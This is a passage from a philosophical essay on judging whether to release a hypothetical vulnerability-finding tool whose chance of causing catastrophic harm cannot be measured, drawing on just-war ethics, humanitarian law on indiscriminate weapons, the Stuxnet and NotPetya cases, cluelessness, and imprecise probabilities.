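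Lazar also objects that, under rules that ignore improbable outcomes, whether an outcome falls below the threshold depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose *p* is 4% and the developer may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1%. She can divide the chain of failures into five types by the industry it affects first, each with a probability of 0.8%. She may then ignore all five and count release as a gain of 800 units, even though its expected value is zero.

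Tarsney still defends a probability threshold, and gives a reason for setting it at one half in the simplest case. Someone has a ticket for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. He would enjoy the game more, but Tarsney assumes that breaking a promise is worse than any loss of enjoyment and that keeping one is better than any gain. If the probability that he promised is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. No consistent weighing of the outcomes could then favour the game. Below one half, the argument does not rule out going.

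This avoids the charge of arbitrariness, but it helps little with releases. Every estimate of *p* for the flaw-finder is at most 5%, so the argument would not forbid release even if the chain caused twenty million units of harm instead of twenty thousand. A lower threshold would forbid more releases, but it would still not depend on the size of the harm.

For products that endanger millions, the result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each person's risk or to the chance that anyone dies. If it applies to each person's risk, a one-in-a-million risk will almost certainly pass, no matter how many people bear it. A 5% threshold for the chance that anyone dies would forbid the scattered accidents but allow the catastrophe. It would also forbid a vaccine that was nearly certain to kill someone among ten million recipients, even if it saved thousands.

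Lazar proposes instead multiplying the strength of each moral reason by its probability. He can still count killing as worse than failing to rescue by giving the reasons against killing extra weight. An agent may also choose an option with less than the highest expected value if the best option would require an unreasonable sacrifice from her. But Lazar thinks that a parent may not divert a trolley away from his own child if it would kill two other people. If so, a developer's lost revenue will hardly excuse a release whose expected harm to outsiders is too great.

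Tarsney objects that this approach gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That may be a serious loss for someone who believes in absolute prohibitions. But almost any widely used technology has some chance of killing somebody, so an account in which both the size and the probability of harm matter seems better suited to judging whether to release one.

### The duty to reduce uncertainty

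Anyone making the calculation also has to choose whose probabilities to use. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar uses the agent's own sincere and sane beliefs, because only these reveal her attitude to her victims. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, a small primate with a similar call, her mistake is very stupid but does not show disrespect. The same reasoning would seem to favour a developer that never tests its product and sincerely thinks it harmless over one that tests it and learns that *p* is 4%.

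Lazar suggests a remedy in *Duty and Doubt*, where he discusses permissibility rather than disrespect. He proposes that the relevant probabilities are those the agent would have after doing the morally appropriate amount of research. He acknowledges that this may be circular, since the agent needs some idea of the risks to know how much research is appropriate.

Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force, derives a similar duty from the example of the two attacks. With better evidence, the commander would have chosen the attack that killed ten people. So if commanders intend to act proportionately, better predictions lead to less harm, and military institutions ought to improve their predictions where they can. Chapa doesn't think uncertainty suspends proportionality in the meantime.

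His evidence is the history of aerial bombing. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half the bombs fall. For American bombers in the Second World War it was about 1,200 feet, and training and disciplined flying reduced it to 1,000. When 47 bombers attacked the Yawata steelworks in 1944, only one of their 376 bombs hit the target area. In the Korean War the radius was 750 feet and later 375, and early laser-guided bombs reduced it to 25 feet during the war in Southeast Asia. Commanders in the Second World War could not predict where a stray bomb would land or whom it would kill, but they still had to judge whether a raid was proportionate, given how bombs performed in practice.

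The figures show that armed forces can greatly reduce an uncertainty, but a commander needs to know more than how accurate a weapon is. In another of Chapa's examples, American cruise missiles hit their intended targets in Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. But Osama bin Laden was not at the Afghan site, and people still dispute whether the Sudanese factory was developing chemical weapons.

Chapa's main concern is deep learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from data and can produce results that neither its users nor its developers predicted. He recommends making such systems easier to explain and teaching commanders how they work. He argues that commanders can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics, but need some understanding of neural networks to recognise when a network's output is likely to be wrong.

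### Technologies without a record of errors

The bombing figures come from measuring the misses over many drops of similar weapons. Using the flaw-finder many times does not provide a comparable record, because *p* is not a rate of accidents per use. The nearest equivalent would be a record of releasing many similar tools. If each had an independent 1.5% chance of setting off a chain, 200 releases in a row without one would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. A developer with such a record could be fairly confident of meeting the two-to-one requirement. Even supporting a limit of 4% would take about 74 releases without a chain. The maker of a new kind of tool has no such record, and any failure while building one could cause a loss of 20,000 units.

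The duty to reduce uncertainty still applies, because there are other ways to learn about a danger. Engineers can run the flaw-finder on isolated copies of the systems that many others depend on. If it finds no serious flaws that criminals could use, one route to a chain of failures becomes less likely. Engineers can also measure how quickly maintainers repair flaws. These tests may give a defensible upper limit for *p* even without a history of disasters, though the limit depends on whether the engineers have thought of the important routes to failure.

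The bombing example does not support the stronger claim that a developer can always judge proportionality in the meantime. A wartime commander who expected most of his bombs to miss still had some idea of how far they would stray, how many he was dropping and how many people lived nearby. The developer of a new technology may have no comparable estimates. Chapa limits the duty he proposes to what is feasible, and a developer who has done every feasible test may still not know whether *p* is above the threshold that would change the decision.

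### Why the probabilities need bounds

None of these accounts requires an exact probability. The developer only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the relevant limit. But if she can't rule out any probability from 0 to 100%, she can't use the two-to-one requirement or a threshold to judge whether release is proportionate. Lazar's argument from disrespect has a similar problem, because Allie's choice reveals how much she values a life only if she has some idea of how likely she is to take one.

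Lazar leaves open what to do when probabilities are imprecise. He imagines a soldier who knows that his friends will be in serious danger if he stays at home, but cannot put a precise probability on their war being unjust. Many people would argue for giving somewhat more weight to what the soldier knows more precisely. For the flaw-finder, this would favour release, because its benefit is better known than the chain of failures. But Lazar also notes that people tend to prefer options with well-defined probabilities. This preference favours withholding the flaw-finder, since in the example not releasing it yields zero for certain. A preference for what is better known therefore cannot settle the decision until we specify whether it applies to single effects or to whole options.

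## The law on weapons whose effects cannot be limited

A commander who cannot estimate the range of civilian harm an attack may do will struggle to judge whether it is proportionate. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, also forbids means of fighting whose effects the user cannot limit, and this rule doesn't depend on such an estimate. It is probably the closest legal precedent for the view that unmeasurable effects can rule out a technology, though it supports a narrower conclusion.

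### Two rules in one article

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC) contains two relevant rules. Article 51(5)(b) is the proportionality rule for attacks, which a commander cannot apply without at least a rough idea of both the harm and the military advantage. Article 51(4)(c) forbids attacks that use "a method or means of combat the effects of which cannot be limited" as the treaty requires, and are therefore of a nature to strike soldiers and civilians alike. A large military advantage does not make such an attack lawful. The ICRC (2020) describes the underlying duty to distinguish civilians from combatants as absolute.

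The standard example is a biological weapon. An army may release a germ against a military base and intend to infect only soldiers, but it loses control of the infection once somebody carries it out of the base. Suppose the army's scientists think there is a 95% chance that the germ will die out inside the base. They would also need to know how bad an epidemic would be if it spread in order to judge proportionality, but applying Article 51(4)(c) depends mainly on whether anyone could stop an epidemic.

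The rule does not specify which limits a weapon's effects must respect. The ICRC admits this in *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, its commentary on the same rule in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The commentary reports that state practice points to weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space. Elsewhere the ICRC explains that the required limits include the ban on disproportionate attacks and the rules protecting the environment. Proportionality therefore matters under both rules, but a critic relying on Article 51(5)(b) has to show that the attacker should have expected excessive harm, while under Article 51(4)(c) it may be enough that the attacker had no means of keeping the harm from becoming excessive.

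States adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because it thought the complexity of paragraph 4 would seriously hamper defence against an invader. It later ratified the treaty without a reservation to the article. Two later treaty texts on conventional weapons repeat the rest of the definition of indiscriminate attacks but omit the clause on effects that cannot be limited. The ICRC still regards the whole definition as customary law and found no official practice to the contrary.

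Few weapons are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC's *Explosive Weapons with Wide Area Effects* puts a weapon in this class only if nobody can aim it or limit its effects as the law requires in any normal or expected use. The report says that "barrel bombs", oil drums packed with whatever explosive is available, have a highly unpredictable destructive radius. But it also says that legal experts and states generally do not treat explosive weapons with a wide impact area as indiscriminate by nature. Using the same weapon may be lawful against an isolated airfield but unlawful in a town.

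### How likely a harm must be to count

The proportionality rule refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", and lawyers disagree about how probable such harm must be. According to Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, delegates to the negotiations of the 1970s chose this phrase over "create a risk of". The official reporting on the negotiations could not explain the difference. Schmitt and Schauss think the chosen wording requires more certainty than the rejected one.

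The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, says that expected harm need not be certain but must be more than merely possible. Most of its experts thought that harm counts in full once an attacker reasonably expects it, while a minority would give less weight to less probable harm. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare counts only harm that is more likely than not.

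Schmitt and Schauss side with the Tallinn minority. They use a version of the expected-harm rule, but ask whether the expected harm is excessive instead of setting a fixed ratio. They offer this as a way of thinking and warn against using it as arithmetic, since nobody can put exact values on the quantities involved. An invented case can still show how much the approaches differ. Suppose an attack on a fuel depot has a 30% chance of killing 20 civilians living nearby.

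| Approach | Deaths that count |
|---|---|
| Tallinn majority, if a 30% chance makes the deaths expected | 20 |
| Tallinn majority, if the deaths are merely speculative | 0 |
| Harvard manual | 0 |
| Schmitt and Schauss | 6 |

Schmitt and Schauss's approach seems the most sensible of these because it neither ignores a serious danger nor treats it as certain. They also defend it on the grounds that commanders follow it in practice. But they too exclude purely speculative harm, without saying where speculation begins, so it is unclear whether a harm with a one-in-ten-thousand chance would count for a ten-thousandth of its size or for nothing.

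The flaw-finder's chain of failures has a probability of at most 5%, so if we borrowed the Harvard standard, we would leave it out of the comparison. Under Schmitt and Schauss's approach, we would count it as up to 1,000 units of expected harm, unless it was too speculative to count.

The legal rule is also lenient about how much harm is too much. Schmitt and Schauss hold that harm is excessive only when it significantly outweighs the advantage, so an attack may be lawful even if the harm is somewhat greater. McMahan's stricter moral standard for harming bystanders requires the good to be substantially greater than the harm. If harm became excessive only at twice the benefit, the flaw-finder would pass whenever *p* was at most 9%, and every estimate of *p* is below that. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, warns that lawful attacks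 are not necessarily morally permissible.

Criminal law is more lenient still. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The word "clearly" excludes borderline cases, and a commander who was unsure of the harm lacks the required knowledge. This leniency is reasonable in a law that can send people to prison, but it makes the Statute a poor guide to what risks a careful person should take.

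### Indirect harm

Suppose aircraft destroy a power station that supplies both an army headquarters and a city. Two workers die in the explosion. Three days later a hospital's generators run out of fuel and several patients die, and within a month people fall ill because the water pumps have stopped. Lawyers call the later harms reverberating effects, and they disagree about whether a commander must count them when judging if the attack is proportionate.

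Schmitt and Schauss report that the 2016 edition of the US Department of Defense's law of war manual excludes remote harms from the comparison because they are so difficult to predict accurately. The manual counts only immediate or direct harms that are foreseeable. Schmitt and Schauss would also count indirect harm if an attacker could foresee it. Their example is a cyber attack that shuts down an electrical grid in midwinter, so that people freeze to death. They would not count mere inconvenience.

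One argument for the American position is that remote military advantages don't count either. Under the British military manual, for instance, a "pious hope" that an attack might help in the long term doesn't count. But the treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" and puts no such condition on civilian harm.

Indirect harm also seems to be predictable sometimes. A planner who knows how much fuel the hospital has and how long repairs usually take may be able to predict the patients' deaths more confidently than the workers' deaths from the blast. There is a better case for leaving out the illness a month later because it is harder to predict, though how much harder depends on what the planner knows about the water supply.

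The ICRC holds that commanders must take into account indirect effects that are reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances. It expects these effects to become more foreseeable as armies gain experience of fighting in cities and learn how essential services depend on each other. It doubts that armed forces consider them enough, and suggests that some attacks judged proportionate might have been judged disproportionate if they had been fully considered.

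On all these views, the proportionality rule gives little support to the argument for withholding a technology because its effects cannot be measured. Under the rule, a harm counts for less or for nothing when nobody has enough evidence to expect it, but in the argument, that lack of evidence is a reason for restraint. Legal support for the argument has to come from the duties of precaution or from the rule against effects that cannot be limited.

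### Precautions and the review of new weapons

Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions even when an attack would be proportionate. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. This is close to the moral requirement of necessity.

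Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The user of a weapon that nobody can call back cannot do this after launch, so she has to rely entirely on what she knew at that point.

Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This resembles a decision about releasing a technology because the state has to examine the weapon before anybody uses it. The state can also approve a weapon for some uses only. If it finds that a weapon is lawful at sea but not in a city, it may keep the weapon for use at sea.

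Sometimes states have gone further and banned a weapon before it was widely used. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the examples of certain exploding bullets in 1868 and, much later, blinding lasers. It describes such early bans as some of the most effective humanitarian disarmament. They are precedents for withholding a technology before it does damage. But the effects of a laser designed to blind people were obvious in advance, so these bans are not precedents for withholding a technology because its effects can't be measured.

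### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The malicious computer program Stuxnet shows that a weapon can spread widely without causing unlimited harm. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It copied itself from one computer to another, and by September of that year the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines. But its destructive part acted only on industrial equipment with a specific configuration, which matched Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there. Owners of other infected computers had to remove the program, but it did not wreck their machinery.

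NotPetya, which struck Ukraine in June 2017, had no comparable restriction. It made data unusable on computers it reached, whoever owned them, and soon disabled systems at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

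Legal judgements about Stuxnet are partly hypothetical because no government has admitted launching it, and it is doubtful whether there was an armed conflict to which the law of war would apply. If that law did apply, Stuxnet probably did not violate Article 51(4)(c) just by spreading, because the uncontrolled infections did not cause uncontrolled destruction.

The case against NotPetya is much stronger. Someone defending the attack under the proportionality rule could say that its makers never expected it to damage a shipping company in Copenhagen, but saying so would come close to admitting that they used a weapon whose effects they could not limit.

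Even so, the $10 billion figure doesn't measure the harm that counts in law. Much of it was lost business, and in Schmitt and Schauss's view intangible harm matters only if it leads to death, injury or damage to objects. Lawyers also disagree about whether erasing data counts as damaging an object. The argument that NotPetya was unlawful is therefore strongest where the malware made equipment unusable or endangered people.

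The makers of Stuxnet probably could not forecast how many computers their program would reach any better than the makers of NotPetya could. They needed a forecast less because they had restricted what the program would destroy. That restriction still depended on how well they knew the target and whether they wrote the program correctly, and a mistake might have damaged other factories.

### Unpredictable weapons and civilian technology

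Article 51(4)(c) supports forbidding a weapon when nobody can confine its harmful effects, but not merely because those effects are hard to forecast. A bomber crew in 1944 could not predict where a stray bomb would land, but the bomb would destroy only what was near it.

Autonomous weapons make this distinction harder to apply. Once activated, they select and strike targets without further human intervention, so the user does not know exactly what they will hit. The ICRC argues that a commander must therefore make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. Commanders can do this only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. If machine learning changes how the weapon works after activation, users may be unable to predict or explain what it does. The ICRC thinks this lack of control could make such a weapon indiscriminate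 by nature.

Unpredictability matters here because it can take away control. An army could still keep control of an unpredictable weapon by placing it inside a fenced, empty site and having it shut down after an hour. The ICRC nevertheless wants a new treaty to prohibit all unpredictable autonomous weapons, as the ICRC (2022) had already recommended. It also wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and to restrict the rest by target, place and duration. The ICRC says that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons, but its request for a treaty suggests that the present rules leave room for argument about unpredictability.

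None of this law applies to the release of civilian technology. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, and Article 36 covers only weapons and other means or methods of warfare. A company that publishes the flaw-finder is not attacking anyone. If an army adopted the tool as a weapon, that army's government, not the company, would have a duty to review it.

The rule can still serve as an analogy. If the developer of the flaw-finder offers only the hosted version, she can contain a chain of failures even though she has no better estimate of *p*. She has no such control after an open release. The analogy therefore counts against open release but doesn't support withholding the hosted service.

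The analogy is imperfect even for open release, because a copied program may do no harm until somebody uses it, whereas a germ spreads by itself. Civilian technologies can also have benefits that spread without anyone controlling them. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass to others. This usually helps to immunise more people, but in rare cases the virus regains its strength and paralyses someone. Health authorities accepted that danger for decades because the vaccine prevented far more paralysis than it caused. A civilian version of Article 51(4)(c) that made no allowance for benefits might have forbidden the vaccine.

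## Effects that nobody can estimate, for release and for withholding

Critics can extend the complaint about the polio vaccine to the whole argument for withholding technologies whose effects nobody can measure. Every action, including withholding a technology, has vast numbers of consequences that nobody can foresee. If this made releasing a technology wrong, it would make withholding it wrong too. It would also have made it wrong to release every past invention. In the early twentieth century, German chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Their process made possible the fertiliser that now helps to feed billions of people, and also explosives that Germany used in the First World War. Nobody at the time could have usefully estimated the balance of these effects, or the effects of keeping the process secret.

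### Lenman's argument

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman published the best-known argument from unforeseeable consequences. He argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, the argument begins with actions that affect who will be born. Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* how common these are. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays her, himself and other travellers by a few seconds. If one of those travellers conceives a child that day, the delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is born, does different things, and has different descendants.

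The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. Lenman infers that if consequentialism is true, we have almost no idea whether most important acts are right, including whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we do know that he did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it. That may save consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Other moral theories can't ignore the problem either. Greaves points out that any plausible theory gives consequences some weight, and a proportionality judgement gives them a great deal.

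### When unknown effects cancel

Greaves argues that the effects of an action don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows from one generation to the next. She also uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects won't roughly cancel out. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, they will on average be about 8 steps from their starting point after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. Similarly, the more effects an action has, the larger the imbalance between good and bad tends to be. So the unknown effects of helping the old lady almost certainly outweigh the help itself, for better or worse, and nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out best.

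If we count all its consequences for all time, nobody will ever know whether a release was proportionate in the fact-relative sense. An evidence-relative judgement is easier because it depends on expected effects. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past her, by an exactly parallel chain of events. Let *V* be the value of some unforeseeable effect, and *r* the probability that it follows from acting but not from refraining. If the reverse is equally likely, the effect contributes nothing to the difference in expected value between the two options, however large *V* is:

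$$rV-rV=0$$

Greaves concludes that effects of this kind can't reverse a judgement based on the foreseeable ones. The flaw-finder will change who is born whether the developer releases it or not, so this doesn't change the expected net value of release. The foreseeable effects also remain just as important. As the MIT notes argue in reply to Lenman, a human life is no less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

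Lenman objects that the cancelling relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should be equally confident of two possibilities when they have no more reason to expect one than the other. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you have no evidence about whether it is red, so the probability of red seems to be one half. But if you divide the possibilities into ten colours, you also have no evidence about which one it is, so the probability of red seems to be one tenth.

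Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but she thinks some restricted version must be true. Without one, we couldn't explain why someone who knows nothing about a coin should be 50% confident of heads, and we would have trouble interpreting medical trials, whose statistics usually start from a similar assumption. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction. Her reply is still convincing in the dictator case, because the two stories match in every detail, whereas "red" and "not red" don't match at all.

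### Specific reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple cluelessness" and argues that they pose no real problem. In "complex cluelessness", we have specific reasons to think one option will have better long-term effects, specific reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save, but leave out the effects on population size. Those effects may be larger than the benefit to the children, and there are serious arguments both that they are good and that they are bad. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that health services funded from abroad may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation don't mirror each other as the two stories about the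 dictator do, and having inconclusive arguments on both sides is no reason to be exactly 50% confident in either.

An unmeasurable effect usually creates complex cluelessness. We have no similar reason to think that withholding the flaw-finder would lead to the same chain of failures, so that danger doesn't cancel out when we compare release with withholding. This partly answers the objection that the argument condemns every action, because someone who opposes release over a named danger isn't relying on the unknown effects that every action has.

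But withholding may also carry a specific danger, which is that criminals may find the same flaws by other means while maintainers are still looking for them. This danger doesn't cancel out either. *Cluelessness* observes that wars, tax increases, career choices and even giving up caffeine can involve competing reasons of this kind. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and Greaves suggests that someone who was paralysed every time would have something close to an illness. A government that refused to act whenever the long-term effects were contested could do very little.

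*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Burch-Brown (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most effects of any single act. Someone might similarly argue that inventions have mostly made people better off, so the next one probably will too. This is some reason to release an ordinary invention, but a weaker reason to release a tool with a known route to disaster. The record also could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to consult it.

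### Sets of probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and many philosophers think a reasonable person would adopt a range, such as 10% to 80%. More precisely, they would represent that person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which gives an exact probability to every claim the person has a view on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members all have precise opinions but disagree with each other.

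Some members of the flaw-finder's committee put the probability above the break-even point of 4% and others put it below, so their expected outcomes range from a gain of 798 units to a loss of 200. Neither release nor withholding is better at every admissible probability.

The committee can't include every possible opinion. Suppose a safe tool always passes a certain test, and a tool of the dangerous kind passes only one time in ten. If the flaw-finder passes, the member who started at 5% should revise her estimate to

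$$\frac{0.05\times0.1}{0.05\times0.1+0.95\times1}\approx0.5\%$$

All the others will be even lower, so every member now favours release. But if the original range had been 0% to 100%, it would still be 0% to 100% after the test. A member who is certain of danger stays certain, and there are others as close to certainty as you like. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia and reports Susanna Rinard's view that total ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Someone who opposes release because *p* could be anything has the same problem, since no finite number of successful tests could narrow the range.

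### Choosing when the probabilities disagree

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules for choosing with a set of probabilities. All three reject an option if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. The hosted service has an expected net value of 600 − 2,000*p*, which is between 500 and about 600 units for every admissible *p*, while withholding the tool completely yields zero. If the developer can offer the hosted service and nothing else is at stake, all three rules therefore reject complete withholding, whichever admissible value of *p* is correct.

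Choosing between open release and the hosted service is harder, because open release is better when *p* is below about 1.1% and worse when it is above. The verdict then depends on how one treats the disagreement:

| Rule | Open release or no release | Open release or hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Permit any option that no other beats on every probability | Either | Either |
| Judge each option by its worst admissible probability | No release | Hosted service |
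| Use one number, here the midpoint of about 2.5% | Open release | Hosted service |

The permissive rule gives no guidance in the cases where people most want it. Greaves compares the result to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people would happily pick at random in the donkey's position, but not when deciding whether to release the flaw-finder. An extra mouthful of hay would also settle the donkey's choice, whereas an extra 100 units of benefit from the flaw-finder would move the range to between −100 and 898, and the rule would still permit either option. In practice, this permission will suit a company that expects to profit from release.

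Greaves also considers a restrictive rule, which permits an option only if no other is better on any admissible probability. For the flaw-finder, this rule forbids both release and withholding, the absurd result that the critics predicted. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. This may describe well how uncomfortable such choices are, but the developer still has to choose.

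Elga has a different objection to permissive rules, and it also applies to judging by the worst probability. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you bet A, which loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and immediately afterwards bet B, which wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. If you accept both, you gain $5 whether or not it rains. A permissive rule lets you refuse both. If you judge each bet by its worst probability, you must refuse both, because A has an expected loss of $5 when the probability of rain is 80%, and B has an expected loss of $7.50 when it is 10%. Similarly, a developer who considers tools one at a time could turn down two releases whose dangers offset each other.

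In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The objection is less serious for someone who plans ahead. A developer who knows that both decisions are coming can at least consider them together, and taking both bets guarantees the same gain whatever the probability.

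Judging by the worst admissible probability also lets the most pessimistic member of the committee decide alone, a weakness it shares with maximin, the rule that judges by the worst outcome. If one adviser puts *p* at 5%, it makes no difference whether the others say 3% or 0.01%. The result also depends on whether anyone has looked for dangers in withholding. Suppose that without the flaw-finder, criminals might exploit a flaw it would have helped to repair, causing a disastrous loss of 20,000 units. Let the probability of this be *q*, also between 0.01% and 5%, and suppose that the tool's benefit of 1,000 units doesn't already include preventing it. The worst expected result of withholding is then a loss of 1,000 units, while that of release is still a loss of 200, so the rule now requires release instead of forbidding it.

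Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Someone with an exact probability of rain will accept at least one of the two bets, but it is hard to say where the exact number should come from. Elga criticises the rule of using the midpoint. Suppose someone's probability that the next object is toothpaste runs from 10% to 80%, and a ticket pays $100 if it is. The rule would require them to value the ticket at exactly $45, which is strange if the evidence is too thin to fix a probability.

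The choice of number can also change the decision. If estimates of *p* ran from 0.01% to 10%, someone who spread her confidence evenly over that range would use about 5%, and release would have an expected loss of about 200 units. Someone who spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, giving the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much weight as 1% to 10%, would use about 1.4% and expect a gain of about 510 units. Elga's position doesn't require people with the same evidence to have the same probabilities, so two developers could reach opposite decisions without either being irrational. Each can use an exact number to decide, but doing so may hide how arbitrary the decision is.

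### What could favour withholding

When the alternative is no release, only the table's rule about the worst probability makes a lack of knowledge a reason against open release, and only if withholding has no comparable danger. So a technology's unpredictable effects can be a reason against releasing it only if release and withholding differ in some other way that makes the unknown harms of release count for more.

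One possible reason to withhold a technology is the severity of the harm it might cause, which can matter even when the harm is unlikely. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that brings its user a modest benefit but has a small chance of killing one person. Even if that chance were low enough to disregard, they think the user should reconsider on learning that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. By the same reasoning, a chain of failures matters more than a delay in repairing ordinary flaws. But severity favours withholding only when the worst plausible result of withholding is milder than that of release. This may be true of a new entertainment product, but is much less likely for a vaccine during a pandemic.

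Irreversibility may be another reason to withhold a tool, since a developer can usually release it later but can't recall published copies. This reason is weaker if the harm done by waiting is also irreversible.

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it looks more promising, because releasing a technology is an action and withholding it often isn't. MacAskill and Mogensen show that this distinction proves too much when people apply it to unforeseeable effects. In their example, someone can gain a dollar by rolling a pair of magic dice. A low total will save a life, and a total that is average or higher will kill someone. Most people who think that killing is worse than failing to save would refuse to roll, since the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. If a harm one causes counts twice as much as an equal benefit, the sum that came to zero for an unforeseeable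 effect becomes

$$rV-2rV=-rV$$

If we accept the usual distinctions between doing and allowing, and between harming and benefiting, unknown effects count against acting instead of cancelling out. The same reasoning applies to driving to the supermarket, which changes who is born and so causes some fatal accidents and prevents others. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that anyone who accepts these distinctions ought to do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd, which they take as a reason to doubt the distinctions. They think the most promising way to keep the distinctions and avoid the conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

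An opponent of release who relies in this way on the distinction between doing and allowing harm would therefore have to condemn every past invention and most everyday acts, such as going to the shops. Withholding can also be an action, as when a company cuts off existing users or a government enforces a ban. It seems better to apply the distinction only to dangers that people can name, but this still requires an explanation of why it shouldn't also apply to unforeseeable harms.

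The explanation may lie in who bears the harm. Nobody can say that a particular stranger is more likely to suffer than to gain from the unforeseeable effects of a drive to the supermarket, so the driver can tell each person affected that the trip made nobody worse off in expectation. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this defence because of a case adapted from Frances Kamm, in which a community could buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance might make everyone safer in expectation, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong.

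The case shows that equal prospects don't always justify killing, but it isn't much like a trip to the supermarket. The community knows in advance when and how the ambulance will kill, whereas the driver has no idea whom the trip might harm or how. The defence therefore seems reasonable for unforeseeable effects, but the developer of the flaw-finder can't always use it for a danger she can identify. If some hospitals run old software that nobody maintains, their patients gain little from the repairs and are exposed to any attack, so release may make them worse off in expectation even if *p* is very uncertain. They have a complaint that a random stranger affected by the supermarket trip does not. Patients whose hospitals would have used the tool to repair their systems may have a similar complaint if the developer withholds it.

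## Harm done by users, and technologies that others will release anyway

Much of the harm that people fear from new technologies would come through somebody else's free choice. If criminals use a tool that finds software flaws to disable a hospital's systems, a patient may blame the developer who released the tool, but the developer can reply that she did not attack the hospital. Whether the release is proportionate then depends on how much of that harm counts against it.

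### Harm through other people's choices

McMahan considers a hypothetical war in which Justitia is defending itself against an unjust attack by Aggressia. Aggressia threatens to destroy the capital of Justitia's closest ally with a nuclear weapon unless Justitia stops fighting. If Justitia fights on, Aggressia will choose to kill millions of people. McMahan finds it hard to believe that these deaths are irrelevant to whether fighting on is proportionate, since Justitia's leaders know that they can prevent them. He also finds it hard to believe that they count as much as deaths caused by Justitia's own weapons. He therefore gives such harm somewhat less weight, but doesn't say how much less.

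Hurka points out that if harm done by others counted for nothing, no war with a just cause could be disproportionate. An enemy who resists a just war acts wrongly, so the enemy would be responsible for all the war's destruction. Similarly, if a developer could disclaim responsibility for all misuse, no amount of crime could count against releasing the flaw-finder.

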